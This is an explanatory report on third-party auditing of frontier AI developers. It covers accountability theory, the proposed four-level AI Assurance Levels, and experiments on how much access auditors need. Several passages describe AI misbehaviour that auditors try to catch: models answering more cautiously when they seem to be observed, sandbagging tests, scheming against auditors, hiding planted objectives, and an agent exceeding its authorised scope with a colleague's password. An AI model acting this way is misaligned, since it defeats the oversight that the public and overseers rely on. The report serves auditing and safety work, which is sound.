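# Third-party auditing of frontier AI developers and their accountability to the public

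## What a third-party AI audit is, and what the public cannot see without one

In a third-party AI audit, someone outside an AI company compares the company's claims, systems or practices with evidence and a stated standard, then reaches a conclusion that other people can rely on. Accountants have long done this for company finances, and testing laboratories for toys and electrical goods. The practice is new for the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and most of its rules are unsettled.

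The case for third-party auditing starts from what economists call an information asymmetry. A developer knows what went into a model, how its own staff use it, which tests went badly and what it did about them. Customers, legislators and the people whom a failure would hurt mostly know what the developer has chosen to tell them. Publishing everything would close this gap, but it would be dangerous. Thieves want the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), and a full account of how a model might help someone build a weapon would itself help that person. An auditor can examine such material in confidence and report the findings.

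These companies are usually called frontier developers because they train models at or near the highest level of capability of the time. Where the frontier lies is partly a matter of choice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is a proposal by more than forty authors, some of them at organisations that do such auditing. It counts a general-purpose system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, and a company as a developer if it trains such a system from scratch or significantly extends an existing one. Each law sets its own threshold, so one may cover a company that another does not.

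### One claim and the ways to check it

Suppose a developer announces: "this model was tested before release and found safe". Who might check that, and how?

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a comparison of audit systems from finance to nursing homes, follows the convention of classifying audits by who does the checking. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product, as when the developer's safety team runs the tests and writes the announcement. In a second-party audit, the other party to a contract has the product examined, as when a hospital that wants to buy the model hires a consultant to see whether it meets the terms. A third-party audit is done by "ostensibly independent parties" engaged for the purpose, usually under standards fixed in advance. Some people would call a consultant whom the developer picks and pays a third party, while others would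 deny that this is external oversight at all. Raji and colleagues therefore examine how an audit is arranged instead of relying on its label.

Outsiders can also check the claim in different ways. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. An outside laboratory might give the model a set of hacking tasks and report how many it completes. The result would be evidence about whether the model is safe, but not about whether the developer ran its own tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations often fail to measure what the assessor wants to measure. Verification confirms a specific claim, in this case that the developer ran its tests before the release date and on the version customers later received. The announcement could pass verification and still mislead if the tests were easy.

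An auditor also judges the developer against a standard. The auditor would ask which policy or law "safe" refers to, whether the developer left out bad results, whether the safeguards tested were the ones in the product, and who had the authority to stop the release. Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" to cover all these activities.

In *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Redwood Research's Buck distinguishes producing new facts about a model from analysing existing evidence. He thinks the two require different skills, doubts that one organisation should do both, and finds it odd that Brundage and colleagues group them together. The distinction is useful for reading the news because much of what is called auditing is fact production. Some of it isn't checking at all. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, lists "supplementation" among the functions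 of outside assessors, meaning extra expertise or staff for the developer's own testing, and concedes that this work is less about evaluating safety claims.

### What outsiders cannot see

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators of frontier models had no better access at the end of 2025 than an ordinary customer. They had black-box access, which means they could enter prompts and read the outputs. White-box access, which includes the model's weights and internal activations, remained very rare.

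The first things the public cannot see are the training data and the checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model saved at successive stages of training. With checkpoints, an examiner could find out when a worrying behaviour appeared. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) observed in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that companies often protect training data and intermediate models as trade secrets.

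Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model within the company, is even harder to observe. Staff may use a model long before its release, or the company may never release it, so tests of public products cannot show what happens during internal use. For its *Progress Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, obtained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about their use. It concluded that AI agents inside AI companies could plausibly begin to operate on a small scale without human knowledge, which customers could not have worked out from the outside.

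The public also cannot see developers' incident logs. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general alleged that the company's best-known security incident of 2026 was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Without the company's records, nobody outside it can verify how many such incidents there were or whether they were serious.

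Safeguards can also hide what a model is able to do. When a public model does not explain how to make a toxin, it may be unable to or it may be refusing, and an evaluator needs a version without the refusals to find out which. The public also cannot see a developer's security arrangements or its records of decisions, such as board minutes, approval emails, and an engineer's written objections to a launch date.

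A model's outputs are also not always a fair sample of its behaviour. Krywko's September 2026 article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, kept the tasks constant and changed only who the model appeared to be talking to. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The average effect was small, but newer models' written reasoning no longer showed that they had recognised their audience.

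Developers publish two main kinds of document about the safety of their models, and they write both themselves. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its properties, its risks and the results of tests. A safety framework is a standing policy on which dangers the company will look for and what it will do if it finds them. Brundage and colleagues compared the policies of companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta with a list of four kinds of risk. The policies fully covered information security, but only partly covered deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Some system cards mention outside evaluators without naming them or explaining their methods, so readers don't know whom to ask about the tests. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. Readers would expect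 to find the claim that a model "was tested before release and found safe" in a system card, but most of the evidence for that claim is elsewhere.

### Accountability needs someone who can act

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens's 2007 article on the institutions of the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. By this definition, an auditor who publishes accurate findings about an AI developer has not done enough to make the developer accountable. Transparency is a precondition of accountability, but information can be public without any particular body scrutinising it, and an actor that faces no possible consequences is merely supplying information.

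Bovens had officials in mind, so his definition needs some care when applied to a company. A minister must answer to parliament, but a developer under no legal duty can often choose whom it talks to and about what. Bovens allows the obligation to be informal or self-imposed, and gives voluntary audits as an example, but he excludes actors who are free to give any account they like. A voluntary AI audit therefore seems to meet his definition only if the developer can't change it or withdraw once the findings are unfavorable.

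The other difficulty is the forum. Bovens (2005) accepted that the general public can be one, but the public cannot summon a chief executive or demand a document. Suppose an auditor discovers that the developer in the example tested an earlier version of the model than the one it released. If the report goes only to the developer, the people who made the claim decide what happens next. If the report is published and no regulator, court, insurer or large customer has grounds to act on it, the developer faces some bad publicity. Bovens counts bad publicity as a consequence, and it can end a politician's career, but it is much less certain that it would make a company withdraw a profitable model.

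An auditor doesn't need the power to punish. Bovens points out that ombudsmen and national audit offices usually lack it; they expose the waste, and parliament puts pressure on the minister. But there must be someone who can apply that pressure and who reads the report. Miranda Bogen, who led responsible-AI strategy at Meta before moving to the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, takes much the same view of frontier developers. Outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", she says in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

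Companies can also use an audit to serve their own interests. Raji and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups, measured by a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. At the same time, the company faced legal action over how it had collected its photographs, an issue the accuracy figure did not address.

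### Five points on which audits differ

An audit's value depends on its scope, the auditor's access and independence, whether the findings are published, and whether they have consequences. Raji and colleagues used a similar list to compare audit systems, but they list professional standards separately and combine disclosure with follow-up.

An audit's scope is what the auditor examines and against which standard. Raji and colleagues recommend narrow questions, such as whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act, because they are easier to answer than broad ones like "Is there bias?" The scope of a frontier developer's audit also depends on whether the auditor examines one model or the company around it. Most assessments so far have examined one model.

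Access covers what auditors may see and whom they may talk to. Unlike AI auditing, every audit system in the survey by Raji and colleagues gave auditors some route to confidential information. Documents alone may not be enough. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is as helpless as one with none, and that auditors need access to people above all.

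An auditor's independence depends on who selects it, who pays it, and who can decline to invite it back. In six of the ten third-party schemes that Raji and colleagues tabulated, the audited party chooses and pays the auditor. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan described the effect of this arrangement on AI evaluators in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. She hears them say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

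Publication covers what outsiders can read and who may remove parts of it. Only three of those ten schemes require any public disclosure of the audit's contents. Buck uses the term "evidence-laundering", which he admits is too harsh, for reports whose conclusions rest on facts they don't state. In the extreme case, the auditor in effect reports that things look fine based on private facts. Such a report may be the only way to publish a conclusion drawn from secret material, but the less a report discloses, the more its readers have to trust the auditor, and the more the auditor's independence matters.

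Consequences are whatever follows from a bad finding, and who has the duty or the power to bring it about.

An audit that is weak on several of these points at once can be worthless. Raji and colleagues judge that an audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from a company auditing itself if the company selects and pays the auditor, decides the scope and the access, and has to do little afterwards.

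### From algorithm audits to frontier developers

Academics and journalists did the early audits, mostly without permission. Gender Shades, a well-known academic audit, found that commercial facial analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The American government's standards institute had tested facial recognition for years before it measured such differences. It then found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

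In 2020, Raji and colleagues, several of them then at Google, observed that outsiders could query a finished product but could not see how the company had made it, and that they usually arrived after the harm. They therefore proposed that a company's own employees audit its systems before launch. By 2022 Raji, with different co-authors, was stressing the limits of that approach, because companies had suppressed their researchers' warnings and Google had dismissed some of its researchers. The later paper examines what outsiders would need to audit these systems properly.

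As attention moved to general-purpose models, other kinds of auditor entered the field. METR and Transluce are non-profits, and Apollo Research specialises in testing whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions. Commercial firms such as Goodfire, which analyses models during training, sell related services. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test some models before release. According to Brundage and colleagues, these bodies have found problems that developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues nonetheless wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing, as they defined it, did not yet exist.

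Demand for auditors rose sharply that autumn, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July and the heads of several leading developers pledged to let outside evaluators in. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter which asks, among other things, that evaluators keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on their findings. California passed two laws on AI auditors, and nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, as Jefferson Public Radio reported. However, Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, and such people are scarce. Krywko noted that there was also no agreed standard for what a rigorous audit of these companies should involve.

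## AI Assurance Levels: a 2026 proposal for auditing whole companies

In January 2026, before that autumn's rush for auditors, Brundage and colleagues proposed that a rigorous audit of a frontier developer should cover the whole company, with auditors stating on a four-point scale how much confidence their work supports. Miles Brundage, the paper's lead author, spent seven years at OpenAI as a policy researcher and adviser. The paper accompanied the launch of his non-profit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes outside audits and works on standards for them. AVERI does not plan to conduct audits itself, and Brundage described it as "a think tank" in Kahn's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

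AVERI had by then raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. Its donors include the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, some current and former employees of frontier developers (none of them executives), and the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer that writes its own AI standards. The paper's 48 authors include two people from that insurer and staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Insurers and evaluators would gain business if developers adopted the plan, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

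The proposal calls for private auditors, for-profit or non-profit, to do the work under public supervision. Its reasons are that most governments probably can't hire and keep enough experts or keep up with the technology, and that no single institution should hold all the power over AI oversight. Governments would set minimum requirements for auditors and punish negligent ones, much as they do in financial auditing. The proposal covers only developers that keep their models' weights private.

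### Why audit the whole company

An auditor can correctly assess what they examined but still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it can happen.

A developer has many models at any time, including research versions, previews for business partners, variants for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who finds the flagship model well controlled may have missed a riskier one. A model can also become more dangerous without any change to its weights if staff relax a filter or connect it to a new tool, which the proposal calls configuration drift.

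A system can be unsafe even when each of its parts seems safe. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may still contribute to the same harm when other software strings many of its actions together. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when a model has worrying tendencies. A company may also guard its public service carefully but leave its model weights exposed. Thieves have already stolen AI research from at least two frontier developers. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the service's filters, so a good report on the filters wouldn't rule out misuse.

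To avoid these errors, the proposal calls for the lead auditor to examine models and systems, computing hardware, and governance together. Hardware is included because a major training run uses a great deal of computing power, so a company's chip records can reveal a model that nobody has mentioned. If the records don't add up, the company may not understand its own activities or may be hiding some of them. Governance includes who can approve a release, what the people who write the safety documents stand to gain, and whether staff describe a habit of cutting corners. The audit also covers internal use because a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer.

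The audit would cover the same four kinds of risk, from deliberate misuse to emotional dependence, that the authors used to compare company policies. The auditor would judge the company against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The authors checked their list of risks against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. The list covered everything except incidents that didn't involve a frontier system, such as those with Waymo's self-driving cars, and minor harms, such as invented citations in a book. This is decent evidence that the list covers the risks from public products, but much weaker evidence for internal use, because a public catalogue includes only failures that outsiders have heard about.

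The proposal leaves out slower changes to society, such as economic upheaval or people losing skills because they rely on AI. It doesn't object to studying these, but it focuses the audit on harm that can be directly linked to one company's action or inaction.

### The four levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) grades the audit, not the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor. The table uses the safety engineering term "safety case", which means a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe.

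| Level | What the auditor examines, and for how long | Main access | Who could still deceive the auditor | What a reader may conclude from a good report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system and the decisions about it, over a few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; company statements; interviews with key staff | Anyone at the company who misstates or withholds something | The auditor found no glaring problem with this system |
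| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practices, over several months | A partial view inside key systems; samples of logs; records of computing use and past incidents; full safety cases; interviews across departments | A company that hides whole systems or keeps trouble out of the sampled records | The company did what it said in the areas the auditor sampled |
| AAL-3, high | Potentially everything the company does, over several years | White-box access to all models; training data; internal messages about safety; authority to examine any decision | A company that corrupts the monitoring or colludes with others; a supplier of tampered chips | The findings are very likely true |
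| AAL-4, very high | The whole company, continuously, by several separately chosen teams | Tamper-evident logs; inspections at short notice; samples of chips to take apart | Someone with a wholly new trick, or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | The findings hold even if the company was trying to cheat |

AAL-1 describes the best of what evaluators were already doing. The auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities, tries to break the safeguards, and otherwise largely trusts the company's statements. A typical finding would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The auditor may miss abilities that appear only with skilled prompting. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level, though they admit that some other professions wouldn't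 call such work an audit. They estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000.

At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on its own checks rather than the company's statements. It repeats a sample of the company's tests to see whether staff ran them as described, tests models with their safeguards removed, and reads release checklists and records of internal warnings. It also interviews staff to learn whether they make decisions the way the written policy says. This can expose negligence and cherry-picked results. An AAL-2 audit costs perhaps $1 million or more, and its findings still depend on the samples being representative and the company not actively deceiving anyone.

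AAL-3 no longer requires most of that trust. The lead auditor stays for years, reviews training runs and releases as they happen, and takes no payment from the developer. Even so, the proposal concedes that a party convinced the company would exploit any opening would not rely on the result when the stakes were very high.

AAL-4 is meant to satisfy that sceptic. The authors took the idea from arms control, where each side assumes that the other might cheat, and they think it may one day be needed to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China. Inspectors would pay whistleblowers, run destructive tests on chips to look for tampering, and use cryptographic checks to confirm what the company's computers had been doing. An audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year.

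The authors recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. As an illustration, they suggest counting a company as leading if, within the past year, it has produced a system no more than three months behind the best. Because deeper audits cost more, they think an audit's depth should match the danger. They expect some future systems to need the highest levels, but they leave the decision about which ones to institutions that don't yet exist. Feasibility also limited what they could recommend for the near term. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year, while AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 impossible with existing methods. Their optimistic estimates were early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, provided large investments began soon.

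The two levels the proposal recommends now would both catch carelessness much better than lying. I think this is the plan's most important limit, and the proposal acknowledges it openly.

### The car that recognised the test

In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The cars ran their pollution controls in full during the test but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. The laboratory results were accurate but useless as a guide to ordinary driving. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on the road.

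An AI developer could cheat in a similar way, by handing over an unusually well-behaved version of its model or training the model on the auditor's questions. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to work in a test environment that the company can't observe. The company would promise not to keep the questions or train on them, and the auditor could plant distinctive text among them to check later whether the company had kept that promise. At AAL-2, the auditor also compares statistical signatures of the audited model and the model that customers use.

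That comparison would not have caught Volkswagen, because its cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road, and the software detected when a car was being tested. A model might learn to do this without anyone at the company intending it. Researchers use the term "sandbagging" for a model deliberately doing badly on a test, for instance to avoid setting off a safety threshold. Auditors can look for signs of it inside the model or, like the West Virginia researchers, test under conditions that resemble ordinary use. The January proposal estimated that AI systems were "at least a few months" from very sophisticated scheming against auditors, which may leave little time to build an auditing profession.

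Verification that survives deception also has to deal with what the auditor never sees. Someone can switch off a safety feature in a moment, or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. An auditor can examine every document provided without knowing that one is missing. The proposal combines rewards for insiders who report omissions with strict accounting for computing power, which would make a secret model hard to conceal. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do.

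### One claim at four levels

Suppose a developer claims that "no internal model has acted outside its authorised scope this year", as a company might well want to. The claim covers twelve months and concerns models that customers may never see. No number of clean records would quite prove it, though a single counterexample would disprove it.

At AAL-1, the auditor would rely mostly on the company's word. In a few weeks with one system, the auditor might learn whether it tends to exceed its instructions in tests, and a manager might sign a statement that no incidents had occurred. The auditor could then report that a short review found nothing to contradict the manager's statement, which would give the public only a little assurance.

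An AAL-2 auditor would read the records of past incidents, sample the logs and talk to engineers in several departments. If an engineer remembers an agent that used a colleague's password, and the incident log has no entry for it, the auditor has found that the company's claim is false and its incident log is incomplete. If the auditor finds no problems, that finding applies only to the systems and weeks in the sample, and a research model outside the sample could still be an exception to the claim.

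With AAL-3 access, the auditor would see every model the company had disclosed and its internal messages about safety, and automated monitoring would run throughout the audit. The monitoring wouldn't cover anything before the audit began, so an auditor who arrived in September would have to judge what happened in March from whatever records the company had kept. After a full year, the auditor could call the claim very likely true, provided that nobody had interfered with the monitoring.

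At AAL-4, the finding would also cover models that the company had tried to conceal. Tamper-evident logs and a full account of the company's computing power would make such models hard to hide, so only an exceptionally inventive deception should go undetected.

Even with complete logs, an auditor needs a written record of what each model was allowed to do. If an engineer gives an agent broad permissions and a vague task, people can read the same log and disagree about whether the agent exceeded its scope, and more access won't settle the disagreement. The auditor would need to agree with the company on a definition of scope before starting, but a company that chose a generous definition could pass at any assurance level.

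### Audits that expire

An audit's findings may become misleading within days or weeks if the company changes the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check each part of a company about as often as that part changes. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year may be enough. A new training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger its own review. Automated tools would monitor what changes fastest, such as the public service's daily behavior, and alert the auditor when something moves outside the approved limits.

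Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level until someone had reviewed the change. Information security and aviation already have versions of this rule.

"Materially" is hard to define. Financial auditors have thresholds for it, but nobody has agreed how large a change in an AI system should count. If every adjustment suspends the certificate, it will hardly ever be valid, but if only a new model does, a company could remove its safeguards and stay certified. The proposal acknowledges the problem and calls for research and a consensus. Auditors could use expiry dates straight away, though these are a cruder remedy. Most of the monitoring, however, belongs to AAL-3 and AAL-4, so for now the answer to stale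 audits depends on methods that are still in development.

### Building a profession

The proposal sets out four tasks: keeping standards high, training more auditors, giving developers reasons to hire them, and making the upper levels technically possible.

To maintain audit quality, the proposal calls for a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. This body would be a private non-profit, so it could pay staff more than a government department could. It would write the standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Until it existed, companies, donors and insurers would fund public reports, at least every quarter, on the number and quality of audits. One measure of quality would be whether two auditors with the same evidence reach the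 same conclusion.

The proposal aims to increase the supply of auditors through heavy recruitment from universities and an accreditation scheme with a basic qualification and specialities such as biosecurity. It also calls for a limited safe harbour, meaning protection from lawsuits and account bans for people who test systems in good faith and follow agreed rules. Auditors are small compared with the companies they examine and might sensibly avoid the riskiest systems without such protection.

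Demand for audits could come from insurers, investors and large customers. Governments could require audits before buying AI for health care or defence. Brundage told Kahn that a publicly traded developer might face shareholder lawsuits if it had neglected to hire auditors and something went wrong. But customers cannot put pressure on a developer that does not prioritise selling to businesses, and the paper gives Safe Superintelligence as an example. A legal requirement would cover such a company. The paper discusses such a requirement without settling on a design, partly because existing laws contain so few substantive standards. Many only require a company to have a safety policy, so an auditor could certify that the company had faithfully followed a weak one.

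The technical task is research and early trials, which the proposal calls for the leading developers to host. Some trials could begin with existing methods, such as placing carefully vetted auditors inside a company.

The shortage of people may be the hardest of these problems. Kahn pointed out that few people understand both the technology and its governance, and that the companies awaiting audit can offer them far more money. Brundage replied by proposing "dream teams" from accounting firms, security testers, AI safety non-profits and universities. This would make better use of existing experts but wouldn't produce many more of them. Each organization might also assume that another has checked the difficult part. The proposal would make a lead auditor responsible for the whole report and suggests that this person sign it.

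A small profession also makes conflicts of interest hard to avoid, since many experts own shares in the companies they would examine. Under the plan, a lead auditor could hold no direct stake in the company, but other team members could if they disclosed it. The paper bases several of its independence rules on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Brundage and colleagues go further than AEF-1 by proposing a waiting period for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction, but only starting at AAL-2. At AAL-1, the level they recommend for everyone, the auditor only has to make the standard disclosures. A larger question is whether an auditor paid by the company can be independent at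 all, and Brundage and colleagues want alternatives to that arrangement.

The methods are also immature. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and one of the paper's authors, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively. Each step from a single model to a larger system, and then to several agents working together, adds more sources of variation. "It's a mess," she said. This is a difficulty for a plan whose main recommendation is to widen the scope of audits. In response, the paper proposes making audits easier to check. Auditors should write down their questions and criteria before they see the results, and keep records that would let another auditor repeat the work.

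I think a better reply is that much of a company-wide audit doesn't depend on the science of testing models. Documents and interviews can often show whether managers followed the release procedure or whether an engineer's warning reached the board, even while experts still argue about how to measure a model's ability to deceive.

### Another test of the plan

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, identifies eight factors that outside assessment needs in order to work, according to its companion article, the Center's survey of recent proposals. The factors respond to three worries: assessors may overlook the most consequential ways in which risks arise, neglect the harms that affect people most, or do more to protect AI companies than the public.

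The plan for assurance levels does well on the first, because it looks beyond the public product to internal models, security and management.

"AI Assurance Levels" does less well on the second. It includes emotional dependence and self-harm, which California's and New York's frontier AI laws leave out, but it applies only to companies that develop frontier models. It would not cover an employer that uses AI to reject job applicants, or many of the people whom AI already affects. "AI Assurance Levels" accepts that other kinds of audit must cover such uses. The Center for Democracy and Technology also considers these ordinary systems, and it bases its warning on hiring tools. New York City's 2021 law required audits of these tools, but the audits' scope was apparently too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

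The full report would go to the developer's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a standard summary of the scope, level and conclusions, and the auditor would confirm that any summary the company published was fair. The authors oppose giving developers broad immunity from lawsuits in return for shallow audits, which would be the most obvious way for the plan to favour companies over everyone else. A subtler way would be to let companies advertise their level. "Audited at AAL-1" sounds like a safety rating, and a customer who hasn't read the paper may not realise that it only describes how thorough the audit was.

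## What experiments show about how much access auditors need

Auditors at the higher assurance levels can look inside a developer's models, on the assumption that more access helps them find more problems. Researchers have tested this assumption by planting biases, secret goals and lies in models and checking which auditors discover them. Extra access often helped, but the size of the benefit depended on the question, and some tools made the auditor perform worse.

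### What each level of access allows

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. The paper adds two kinds of access to the familiar black-box and white-box ones:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test questions, hand-written attacks, attacks copied from other models |
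| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability the model gave each word | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| White-box | Weights, activations and the ability to retrain the model | Automated attacks, study of the model's internals, searches for suppressed abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents, the developer's own test results | Tracing a fault to its origin, choosing tests the developer hasn't run |

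An auditor can also have what the paper calls de facto white-box access, where they can run any analysis on the company's servers but cannot copy the weights.

A model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so black-box auditors test whatever seems relevant and can miss unusual failures. They also can't examine a model separately from the filters around it. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because its explanations often don't match its reasoning.

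With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which change to a prompt would push the model towards a failure instead of guessing. Retraining the model on a few harmful examples can show whether a dangerous ability is absent or merely suppressed. Internal evidence can also suggest that a fault does not exist, which is hard to show from outputs. For example, if no classifier could tell from a chatbot's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, this would be better evidence that the chatbot does not pander to users' politics than any number of unbiased replies. Casper and colleagues admit that the methods for reading activations are imperfect.

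*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), by Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur, treats black-box testing as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests work on any kind of model, carry fewer of the risks of deeper access, and show how the system would behave in practice. This position is compatible with the case for white-box access, since the minimum may not be enough, but it leaves open when an auditor needs more.

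### Why developers hold back

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) write in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that developers resist deeper access mainly to protect trade secrets and private information. The worry has some basis, because outsiders with only an ordinary programming interface have worked out characteristics of a model, extracted text from its training data, and used its answers to train an imitation.

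Casper and colleagues think that developers can reduce these risks to roughly those they already accept. Auditors could write their tests on a mock model and have the company run them on the real one. They could also work on the company's premises under confidentiality agreements, much as more than 300 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites. Employees may be a greater danger to trade secrets than auditors, since competitors regularly try to hire them. Confidential computing, which uses protected hardware, could reduce the risks further. Developers would still have another reason to refuse, because an auditor with more access may find something embarrassing.

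### Planted secrets

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which teams investigated a language model with a hidden objective. As Goyal and colleagues recount, a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while the team limited to prompts and answers did not. This supports the case for deeper access, but a developer might agree to share only the weights or only the training data. Because the successful team had both, the comparison alone can't show whether it needed to look inside the model or could have found the objective in the training data.

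Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, including Marks, ran a much larger test in *AuditBench* (2026). They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. The auditor was an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

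With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which didn't use the model's internals, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied scraps of text, which the audited model continued without the usual chat formatting. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier models, but made almost no difference on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations. A tool that altered the model's activations to make it more honest reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%.

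These results don't mean that ordinary customers can audit as well as insiders. The best black-box tools need control over the raw text that reaches the model, which a chat window doesn't provide. The agent's own ability may also have limited the results, since it sometimes barely used a tool, failed to separate useful evidence from noise, or drew no conclusion from good evidence. A human expert or a stronger agent might learn more from the same access.

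In the experiments of *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026), audit reports cited an average of 3.87 pieces of evidence with black-box material and 10.13 with white-box material. But reports still cited 9.65 pieces in a control version that shuffled the relevance of the white-box material. The amount of internal evidence a report cites may therefore be a very weak sign of whether the auditor understood it.

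A tool's value can change even between similar questions. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes an agent that searched clinical models for planted biases. All three white-box methods helped on models with a racial bias, but altering the activations lowered the agent's recovery score by 0.21 on models with an age bias.

### Trading access for data and computing power

If a developer refuses to give an auditor deeper access to its model, the auditor might ask for more queries instead. Goyal and colleagues measured how far extra queries can make up for limited access. They varied the auditor's access to the model, the number of queries and the auditor's computing power, and recorded how well the audit went with each combination.

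Their simulated auditor is a probe, which is a small neural network that learns from labelled examples to do one audit task. Its number of parameters stands for computing power. Access starts with the model's output alone, then adds the score or probabilities behind it, and then the model's hidden layers, beginning with the one nearest the output. The researchers tried every combination on three tasks:

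| Task | Models | Data | Probe parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

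The **fairness gap** is the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. If it approves 60% of one group and 50% of the other, the gap is 0.10. The experiments measured the average error in the probe's estimate of this gap. Opening the model reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

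**Manipulated answers.** In this scenario, a dishonest developer responds to a query with the model's answer to a different input. Goyal and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. When the probe saw only the model's yes-or-no answers, AUROC stayed at about 0.5 however many queries or parameters the probe had. On average, access to the score behind each answer raised AUROC by 0.08, and access to the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer, which is closest to the input, added 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, especially at the higher access levels.

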